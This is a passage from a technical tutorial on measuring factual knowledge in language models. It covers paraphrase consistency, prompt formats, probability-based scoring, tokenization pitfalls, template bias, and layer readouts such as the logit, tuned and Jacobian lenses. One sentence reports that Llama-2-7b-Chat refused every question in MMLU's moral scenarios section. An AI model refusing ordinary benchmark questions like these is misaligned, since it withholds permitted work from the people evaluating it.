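Any single wording may fail for reasons specific to that wording, so researchers also write several templates for the same relation and check whether the answers agree. The standard set is ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. The team started from LAMA's templates, added correct paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, searched Wikipedia for sentences containing known subject-object pairs, and wrote further versions themselves. Annotators who checked a sample agreed that 95.5 percent of the template pairs were paraphrases.

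To compute consistency, the researcher fills all $n$ templates of a relation with one subject, records the top answer $\hat{y}_i$ for each template, and counts the pairs of templates that agree:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } i<j \text{ with } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a model completes three out of four templates about where the painter Anne Redpath died with "Edinburgh" and the fourth with "London". Four templates make six pairs, of which three agree, so the one deviating answer lowers the consistency for this subject from 100 to 50 percent. The final score averages over subjects and relations. Elazar and colleagues used only the 31 relations that allow one correct object per subject, and they let the model choose only among the objects that occur with the relation, which makes agreement easier.

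BERT-large was the most consistent model tested, at 61.1 percent. RoBERTa-large, a related model, scored 56.3 percent. High consistency doesn't require knowledge, since a baseline that always gave the relation's most common object was 100 percent consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate. Still, BERT-large gave the same answer across templates more often for facts it answered correctly with at least one template (65.2 percent) than for facts it never answered correctly (48.1 percent).

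ParaRel also shows how much an estimate of a model's knowledge depends on the rule for counting a fact as known. BERT-large gave the right object for 48.1 percent of facts with LAMA's original templates. That figure falls to 29.5 percent if every template must succeed and rises to 65.7 percent if one success is enough. The strict rule penalises the model for awkward templates, while the lenient rule counts lucky answers, because the model gets more than eight attempts per relation on average.

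Larger models have improved on this, though slowly. Hagström and colleagues removed ambiguous entries from ParaRel (one listed the SNES-CD console as made by Sony, another by Nintendo) and tested Meta's LLaMA models of early 2023. Consistency rose from 67 percent at 7 billion parameters to 71 percent at 65 billion, compared with 60 percent for BERT-large on the same data. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the test itself. For example, the candidate birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, and exact matching counts these as different answers even when both are true. All the models were less consistent where the wording was unidiomatic.

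Later studies mostly measure something else, so their figures don't extend this series. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics and let them answer freely. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 47 percent of the paraphrase sets received conflicting results. For the factual questions, the team compared only whether answers were correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement. The models would have looked even less consistent under ParaRel's rule. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different answers for 15 to 30 percent of paraphrased benchmark questions.

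Disagreement between paraphrases can also help correct a model's confidence estimates. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used five templates per relation, three from the BEAR dataset and two generated by ChatGPT, and compared models' confidence with how often they were right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap was 0.114 when confidence came from one template. It fell to 0.034 when they averaged confidence over all five, counting zero for any template that produced a different answer. A confident answer to one fluent prompt is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even from a recent model.

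### Statements, questions, instructions and worked examples

An unfinished statement is the only prompt format that makes the answer the next word without further help. After "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" the next token may be a line break, "The" or "It". Researchers usually deal with this by adding "Answer:", but the answer then follows a colon, which caused serious problems in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. The phrasing of a question can also have a large effect. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts whose text contradicted a fact the models had memorised. Changing only how the question was phrased moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

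An instruction can state the type and length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues used "Predict the [MASK] in each sentence in one word," which makes templates with a blank in the middle usable for next-token models. But this prompt tests both factual recall and instruction following, so a model may fail even when it can recall the fact. In the same team's measurements, instruction tuning made models better at following this instruction but worse at recalling facts. In the study by Pecher and colleagues, wrapping the prompt in chat markers improved the answers that models wrote out but lowered accuracy when the team compared next-token probabilities, probably because a chat reply doesn't have to begin with the label.

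A prompt can use worked examples to show the model what is wanted instead of describing it, for example "The Colosseum is located in the city of Rome. The Space Needle is located in the city of Seattle. The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Pecher and colleagues got their most reliable improvement from two examples per class, and the gain was especially large for minimal prompts. Zhao and colleagues tried four examples of different kinds with Llama3-8B. Examples of the same relation helped more than examples of random relations, and those that also shared the template made the answers most consistent.

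Examples might help by supplying information about the subject or by showing the format. Jang and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation, although they trained their models on examples instead of putting them in the prompt. They first trained one model on capitals that were all wrong, in the form "Capital of A: B." It later retrieved new capitals after a colon or in a list 68 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a model that had seen only statements. Earlier training on currencies raised the figure to 94 percent.

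The plain statement is usually the best format to start with when studying how a model recalls a fact. It is short, works with base models, and contains no example city for the model to copy. Worked examples are more useful when the task is hard to convey, as with sentiment labels. A researcher who changes the format after a prompt fails should report both results, because the difference between them is a finding about retrieval.

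### Prompts found by optimisation

People who write templates can miss the wording that works best for a model, so some researchers have automated the search. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) started with placeholder tokens beside the subject and replaced them one at a time. It used the model's gradients to estimate how each replacement would change the probability of the correct object, and kept the replacements that worked best on a set of training facts. The resulting prompts often read as gibberish, but BERT gave more correct answers with them than with LAMA's handwritten templates. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) optimised the input vectors directly, so the prompt no longer had to consist of real words, and scored higher still.

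With optimised prompts, a LAMA score is no longer a lower bound on what a model knows, because the test facts, though new, resemble the facts used to optimise the prompt. If most of the training subjects are native French speakers, the search can find a prompt that makes "French" probable after any name. That prompt will get many test subjects right even if the model has stored nothing about them. The search can also learn subtler regularities, such as a link between French first names and the answer "French".

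Zhong and colleagues tested for this by replacing all the weights in BERT with random numbers and running the same optimisation on the result. A random network has stored no facts, so whatever it gets right on new subjects must come from the training facts through the optimised prompt. The random network did predict some test facts correctly. In a second control, they randomised only the vectors that represent the input tokens and kept the rest of the network. They also split the test facts into an easier group, which a model could predict from the training facts alone, and a harder group, which it could not. Their optimised prompts still beat the handwritten ones on the harder group, so part of the gain probably came from better recall.

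The random-network control is better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out. A random network is hard to steer with a prompt, whereas a trained one already has directions for "French" and for French-sounding names that an optimised prompt can exploit. So even if a method scores low on the random network, it may still have learned from its training facts when applied to the real model.

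## Measuring the answer in the output probabilities

A next-token distribution may have more than 100,000 entries, so a researcher comparing prompts or models has to reduce it to one or two numbers. Different ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

### Five measures of one prediction

Suppose, with invented figures, that after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" a model gives " the" a probability of 0.40, " Paris" 0.25 and " Rome" 0.01. The other tokens share the remaining 0.34, and each of them gets less than " Paris". (The quotation marks include the space before each word because most tokenizers make it part of the token.)

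Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the correct answer is the most probable token, so this prompt counts as a failure. The rank of " Paris" is its position when the tokens are in order of probability, and here it is second. Its probability is simply 0.25. For the share among listed candidates, the researcher picks a set $C$ of possible answers and divides the probability of the answer $a$ by their total:

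$$s(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{c \in C} p(c)}$$

With Paris and Rome as the only candidates, the share of " Paris" is 0.25/0.26, or 96 percent. The logit difference between the two is

$$z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}} = \ln\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Rome})} = \ln 25 \approx 3.2$$

A researcher who has only the probabilities can therefore still compute the difference.

| Measure | Value for " Paris" | What it suggests if reported alone |
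|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Incorrect | The model doesn't know where the tower is |
| Rank | 2 | The model nearly got it right |
| Probability | 0.25 | The model is unsure |
| Share of the Paris–Rome total | 96 percent | The model is almost certain |
| Logit difference from " Rome" | 3.2 | The model strongly favours Paris over Rome |

The first three measures depend on how much probability goes to words such as " the". If a change in wording raised the probability of " the" to 0.80 and cut every other probability to a third of its value, " Paris" would fall to 0.083, but its share and the logit difference would stay the same. The share and the logit difference are therefore better for studying the association between the tower and its city. The plain probability is the better measure of what the model is about to write.

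The share and the logit difference depend instead on the choice of rival, and Rome is a weak one. If the rival were " France" with a probability of 0.15, the share of " Paris" would drop to 62.5 percent and the logit difference to 0.5. With only two candidates, the two measures give the same information, but the share hardly changes once a preference is strong. Logit differences of 5 and 10 correspond to shares of 99.3 and 99.995 percent. Partly for this reason, researchers who patch activations often track the logit difference.

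A share can also look normal when the model is about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right after seeing only a short note, and permitted the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The team rescaled the probabilities of those five numbers to add up to one. But Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question. A letter was its most probable next token for 118 of 120 prompts, and the median total probability of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$. In a larger test with three Qwen3 models, the rescaled forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. Their average AUC was 0.49, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly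 chosen failure.

Tiny probabilities can still carry information, though, as they did for the film-review labels in the study by Pecher and colleagues. Guo and colleagues found another example in lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of "True". On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ in the same three models, because the models were about to write the labels "(A)" or "(B)" instead. The library's score had an AUC of 0.47, but the AUC rose to 0.86 when the team divided the probability of "True" by the total for both words. A low total is therefore a reason to check what the model is about to write and to test the score against known outcomes before trusting it.

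### Spaces, split words and shared beginnings

To a model, " Paris" and "Paris" are different tokens. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the expected token is " Paris", so software that looks up "Paris" will report a very low probability even when the model's prediction is correct. Ending the prompt with a space creates a different problem, because the space becomes its own token and "Paris" has to follow it as a separate token, a sequence that is rare in ordinary text.

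*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how the treatment of the space before the answer letter affects multiple-choice scores. Many evaluations end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters, but some put the space in the prompt and others join it to the letter. Joining it to the letter improved the accuracy of all 15 models on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects. Most of the gains were below two points, but they changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 percent with a separate space, but Qwen won by 83.2 to 82.6 when the space was joined to the letter. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen's gain was over 11 percent.

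When two answers share their first token, as San Francisco and San Diego share " San", the logit difference at that position is zero whatever the model has learned. The chain rule gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ with $k$ tokens after the prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Suppose that after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" a model assigns " San" a probability of 0.80, and that after " San" it assigns " Francisco" 0.95 and " Diego" 0.02. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.76 for San Francisco and 0.016 for San Diego. To compare the cities at a single position, a researcher can append " San" to the prompt and compare the probabilities of " Francisco" and " Diego" as the next token.

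Adding a space before each answer to fix the spacing can also make the answers start with the same token. Guo and colleagues tested G-Eval, a prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt ends in a colon with no space after it. In Qwen3-4B, the five ratings had a total probability of about $10^{-5}$. When they put a space before each rating, the total rose to 0.994. But the tokenizer made the space a separate token, so all five ratings began with the same token and received the same score. They therefore recommend tokenizing each answer as a continuation of the actual prompt and checking that the first tokens differ.

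The chain rule multiplies numbers below one, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. A common remedy is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. This can overcompensate, because the later tokens of a split name are often almost certain given the first. For example, a rare city's name might have three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.99 and 0.99. The whole name has a probability of about 0.02, but its average per token corresponds to 0.27, which is higher than the 0.25 for " Paris".

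Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested averaging on the largest GPT-3 model in *Surface Form Competition*. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6 to 77.2 percent on HellaSwag but lowered it from 73.5 to 67.0 percent on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For place names, choosing candidates with the same number of tokens is usually simpler.

### Several names for the same answer

A model may divide the probability of the right answer among several ways of writing it, such as "Ho Chi Minh City" and "Saigon". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Puddle" can then receive more probability than "whirlpool bath" because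 it is a more common word.

Their main test used COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM". The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16, while the equally good "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability of about −20. They then reversed the sentences, giving the model "It was 3 AM so" and measuring the probability of "the bar closed". The same words were now scored for every option, and their log-probability was about −12 after either time.

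On the reversed questions, all the scoring methods that used the question had identical accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that surface form competition was the main reason for the lower scores of plain probability. But these methods have to agree when every option is scored on the same words. Comparing the accuracy of plain probability before and after the reversal is more informative. It rose by four points in the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 but fell by 1.6 points in the largest GPT-3. The reversed sentences were probably less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but the results don't establish how much of the error came from competing synonyms.

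Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit the possible effect without listing every synonym. If the total probability of the listed answers is $M$, synonyms cannot change which answer wins when

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two highest-scoring answers on the list. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would only reach 0.45. In the Eiffel Tower example, 0.74 lies outside the two candidates and their gap is only 0.24, so the inequality doesn't settle the matter. The researcher would have to append " the" and see whether the text was heading for "the French capital" or "the Italian capital".

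Listing the answer options in the prompt and adding worked examples concentrates probability on those options. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated that, with two examples in the prompt, synonyms could have changed at most 5 percent of the instruction-tuned models' predictions on each of three datasets. But accuracy fell substantially for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, even as they put more probability on the options. For a factual prompt whose answer is a place, adding up the probabilities of the place's few names is often enough.

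### Answers that the template favours

Just as "the city of" favours famous cities, "[X] was born in" favours large cities whatever the subject, because many texts mention people born in them. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) investigated how much this contributed to BERT-large's results on LAMA. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, in which each of a relation's possible answers was correct equally often. BERT's average accuracy with the handwritten templates fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI.

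BERT's predictions had barely changed to fit the new facts. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common correct answers for a relation covered 7.8 percent of the cases, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52.2 percent. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, giving BERT prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", where each mask is a blank. For more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution of answers had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions from prompts that included the subjects.

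They concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the template, with moderate guidance from the subject. Their figures are consistent with somewhat more knowledge than that, because giving the same answer for every subject would be right in at most 1.7 percent of WIKI-UNI cases on average, and BERT was right almost ten times as often.

Template bias can also make a bad prompt look good. For the relation between people and their places of work in LAMA, the template "[X] used to work in [Y]" gave 11.0 percent accuracy. The template "[X] was born in [Y]", found by an automatic search, gave 40.3 percent even though it expresses a different relation. Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the answers the second template makes likely and the answers in the dataset.

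To correct for the bias, a researcher can run the same prompt with a neutral subject and subtract the log-probabilities:

$$S(a) = \log P(a \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(a \mid \text{same prompt with a neutral subject})$$

Take "Shirley Bassey was born in the city of", where the correct answer is Cardiff, and use "This person" as the neutral subject. With invented probabilities:

| Answer | After "Shirley Bassey" | After "This person" | Corrected score |
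|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.10 | 0.20 | $\ln 0.5 = -0.7$ |
| Cardiff | 0.05 | 0.001 | $\ln 50 = 3.9$ |

London is the more probable answer, but the singer's name halves its probability and makes Cardiff fifty times as likely. The correction therefore puts Cardiff first. This is good evidence that the model associates her with Cardiff, although it is still more likely to write "London". The neutral prompt can also help identify facts that a model could get right by guessing.

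Holtzman and colleagues correct for synonyms in a similar way, dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "because" in the example about the bar. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, this method was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 percent of their datasets.

The correction penalizes a common answer even when it is right. Suppose another singer was born in London, and her name raises the probability of London from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of Cardiff from 0.001 to 0.002. London's corrected score is 0.4 and Cardiff's is 0.7, so the correction selects Cardiff, even though the model gave it a probability of only 0.2 percent. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an answer that is correct for many questions has a high neutral probability, so it receives an artificially low score for each of them. On ARC Easy, where Holtzman and colleagues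 found many stock answers, the correction lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

The corrected score also depends on the neutral subject. Using "The Welsh singer" as the neutral subject would make Cardiff more likely and so reduce its corrected score. Very small probabilities after the neutral subject also cause error, because a drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the score. A researcher can average over several neutral subjects, exclude answers that are improbable after the real subject, and also report the uncorrected probabilities.

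### Measuring a preference or asking about it

A researcher can also ask the model for a judgement instead of reading its probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on knowledge of language. For example, a researcher can test subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or by quoting the fragment and asking the model which word is most likely to come next. The second prompt, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic, tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can answer a question about a sentence.

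They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from recent news;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the", in 395 pairs;
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

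The last two tasks used the same 735 sentence pairs. For each task, Hu and Levy compared the direct measurement with three metalinguistic prompts in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result, though exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models on the archer task. Models that performed above chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences together than when it showed one at a time. Answers to the prompts correlated less with the direct measurements as the task and prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

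Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the rule. This conclusion is well supported, but their finding that direct measurement works better is less general. They tested only three kinds of question, gave no worked examples and included no chat models. In the first task, direct measurement also had a built-in advantage, because they scored each method by the probability of the original next word.

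Later studies have found mixed results. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is appropriate, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. The test used 282 such pairs, each with eight ways of marking the emphasis. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences did better than chance in every model, and better than asking the model which sentence was better in the smaller ones. But in the three largest Gemma 4 models, asking worked much better.

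Pasternak suggests that models rarely write capitals or bold type without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to detect. This matters less when the model only has to read the emphasis. To test this explanation, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols that a model would be even less likely to write. Both methods performed worse, but direct measurement declined proportionally more, as he had predicted. Probabilities can therefore underestimate what a model has learned about text in an unusual style.

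*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how readily a weaker word implies that a stronger one doesn't apply, as "some" often implies "not all". Here too, metalinguistic prompts generally did better than direct probabilities. For some questions, direct measurement isn't possible. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) examines whether a model takes "he" to mean John or Bill. Both readings use the same token, so its probability cannot distinguish them.

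One weakness of prompted answers is that they may depend on the order of the options. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) gave 19 models 1,444 pairs of sentences, one following standard Ukrainian and one not, and asked about each pair in both orders. Ten of the models almost always chose the same position, picking the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of pairs. The model with the third-highest accuracy for prompted answers was consistent on fewer than one pair in five. Instruction tuning affected consistency more than model size did.

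The same study also shows a limit of direct measurement. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when addressing someone, but the models gave this form the higher probability in only 15 percent of pairs, compared with 95 percent for subject-verb agreement. The required form is often slightly longer, which can lower its probability, but dividing by length raised the figure from 15 to only 32 percent. These results show that the models were more likely to write the ordinary form, but not whether they had learned the rule, since a person can also know a rule of formal grammar and not follow it. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) takes this doubt further. Its comparisons in eight models included less common grammatical sentences, which can be improbable without containing any error.

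Direct measurement also requires access to the probabilities. Hu and Levy report that two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users request the probability of a token of their choice from one of its models. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT returned probabilities for at most the top five tokens and Gemini returned none. With only the top five, a researcher cannot compute the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" if " Rome" ranks sixth.

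### When the first token is not the answer

An instruction-tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer, but software that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D will still pick a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked how often that letter matched the model's written reply. They tested six Llama 2 and Mistral models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, and used trained classifiers to identify the answer in each reply.

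For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the first tokens and the written answers disagreed on up to 66 percent of the survey questions and on 51 percent of the MMLU questions. Its MMLU accuracy was 41.0 percent for the written answers and 34.9 percent for the first tokens. Disagreement was much lower in the larger Llama-2-70b-Chat, at 13 percent on MMLU, and between 9 and 15 percent in the Mistral models. Telling a model to begin with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Showing the format with an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch for most models. With that example, C had the highest first-token score in Llama-2-70b-Chat for about 85 percent of the survey questions, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

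Wang and colleagues recommend reading the written answer, and *Look at the Text* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from tests with altered prompts. Written answers were more robust to the changes than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model where the two matched. But the written answer isn't always the better measure of knowledge. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written score there reflected its safety training.

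The first token can be misleading even when it is a valid option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token could be mistaken for option A. Output prefilling addresses this by writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that the answer comes next.

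Guo and colleagues tried this in their forecasting task by starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". In all nine models they tested, the median total probability of the five permitted numbers rose from below one half to above it. In the three Qwen3 models that had performed at chance, the average AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor, with an average squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would achieve.

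Newer models can give nearly all the probability to one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its top first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When forced to start with less probable tokens, down to the twentieth in rank, the model solved nearly as many problems, so the first token's probability mostly reflected how fixed its opening was. The base model's accuracy fell from 70 percent with the top token to 55 percent with the twentieth.

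A researcher can apply the same remedy to use the Eiffel Tower prompt with a chat model. They put the question in the user's message and begin the model's reply with "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The next token should then be " Paris", which they can check by letting the model finish the sentence.

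## Reading the prediction inside the model

A model computes its logits from its last layer's activation, which dozens of earlier layers have shaped. Researchers study those earlier layers in two ways. A layer readout decodes an activation into token scores, as if the model made its prediction at that layer. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run and measures how the prediction changes. A readout needs only one prompt, whereas patching needs two runs that differ in some way, and that difference determines what the result measures.

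### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest readout, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It sends the activation from an intermediate layer straight to the model's output step:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at one position after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before $W_U$. The activation after the final layer is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

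The logit lens only works if the intermediate layers represent tokens in roughly the same coordinates as the last one. A model could instead rotate all its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the logit lens would then produce nonsense. The post suggests two reasons GPT-2 doesn't do this: adding to a vector keeps it in the same coordinate system by default, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

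In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", the readout favoured "million" and later a comma, while the correct word was "billion". Other readouts are harder to interpret. The model correctly repeated "plasma" from an earlier use of the same phrase in the sentence, but at the last position the lens ranked the word low until the very end of the network. The readout would look the same whether attention fetched the word late or the word arrived earlier in a form that the lens could not decode.

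The logit lens worked less well on later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, so the readout at "Tower" would tend to be "Tower".

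They also found that the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged its distributions over a large sample and compared the result with the average of the model's real outputs, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A high score for "Paris" in a middle layer may therefore have little to do with the Eiffel Tower. Running the lens on the Colosseum prompt as well can check for this, because a bias towards "Paris" should appear there too.

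Some researchers avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only in the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as causal evidence.

### The tuned lens and what it adds

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch between layers by fitting a small conversion for each one:

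$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates, and the constant vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the readout is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final distribution on ordinary text. The resulting readouts were less biased than those of the logit lens and predicted text better. A tuned lens fitted to a base model also worked well on a version trained further for chat, which helps when comparing the two.

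The tuned lens can make a computation visible in much earlier layers than the logit lens does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model predicts "worst" from "the best of times". With the logit lens, the relevant components look like noise until layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, a component in layer 3 promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite".

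Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with learned lenses on a larger scale. They used the official tuned-lens code to fit learned lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and checked how often the top token at each layer matched the model's final prediction. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the logit lens matched about 1 percent of the time. The learned lens matched at about 20 percent of positions after the first layer according to the paper's introduction, or 28 to 33 percent according to its results section. In the long middle stretch of layers, the learned lens reached about 56 percent, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the logit lens. The logit lens caught up only near the final layer.

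Lombardo and colleagues infer that the model puts several candidates into the residual stream at the start and uses most of its layers to choose between them. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Much of the early success could simply reflect how easy many tokens are to guess from the one before, as "el" is from "iff". The figures are averages over ordinary text, which contains many such cases, so they don't show that "Paris" is decodable after layer 1 at the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt. By that point, only one layer of attention could have carried information from the tower's name to "of".

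Another difficulty is that a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may learn to infer the answer from clues that the model has not yet used to reach it. It can also default to common tokens, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds frequent tokens ranked highest in its readouts from early layers.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a readout with a different aim. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model has available to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Their Jacobian lens is

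$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at position $t$ would alter the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The team averaged it over positions and a thousand samples of text. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, this method converts the activation before decoding it, but it uses the averaged derivative for the conversion instead of training one to match the model's output.

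The difference between the lenses matters most when the answer depends on an unstated step. In one of the team's prompts, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments in the first 58 percent of the model's depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent onwards and ranks "Mars" lower. On its own, the tuned lens would suggest that the model had reached its answer before identifying the planet.

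*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, reproduces the comparison on the open 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" among the top tokens at layer 21 and first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and then "eight" at layer 29.

A tuned lens can match a model's output well without revealing how the model computes it. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. This constant can't fully explain the figures of Lombardo and colleagues, since no single token is likely to be right at a fifth of all positions. Gurnee and colleagues also found the tuned lens less useful for revealing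 the model's computation than even the logit lens, which recovered much of the same content as their own lens in the later layers.

Critics of the tuned lens may be too dismissive of it. It revealed the intermediate "opposite" in the "best of times" example, perhaps because the researchers applied it to a single component's contribution rather than the whole activation. The Jacobian lens also has weaknesses. Its readouts are noisy in the first third of the model, it covers only concepts with single-token names, and through most of the network it predicts the final output worse than the logit lens does. The tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out how early the output becomes predictable.

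A fair test of a readout needs a prompt with a known intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the intermediate concept is a single token, does not appear in the prompt and differs from the answer. They also chose in advance where to look for it. The Eiffel Tower prompt doesn't meet these conditions, because the model may go from the tower to Paris without any intermediate step that a researcher could name beforehand. A readout on this kind of prompt can show when "Paris" becomes decodable, but it can't easily reveal an unstated step.

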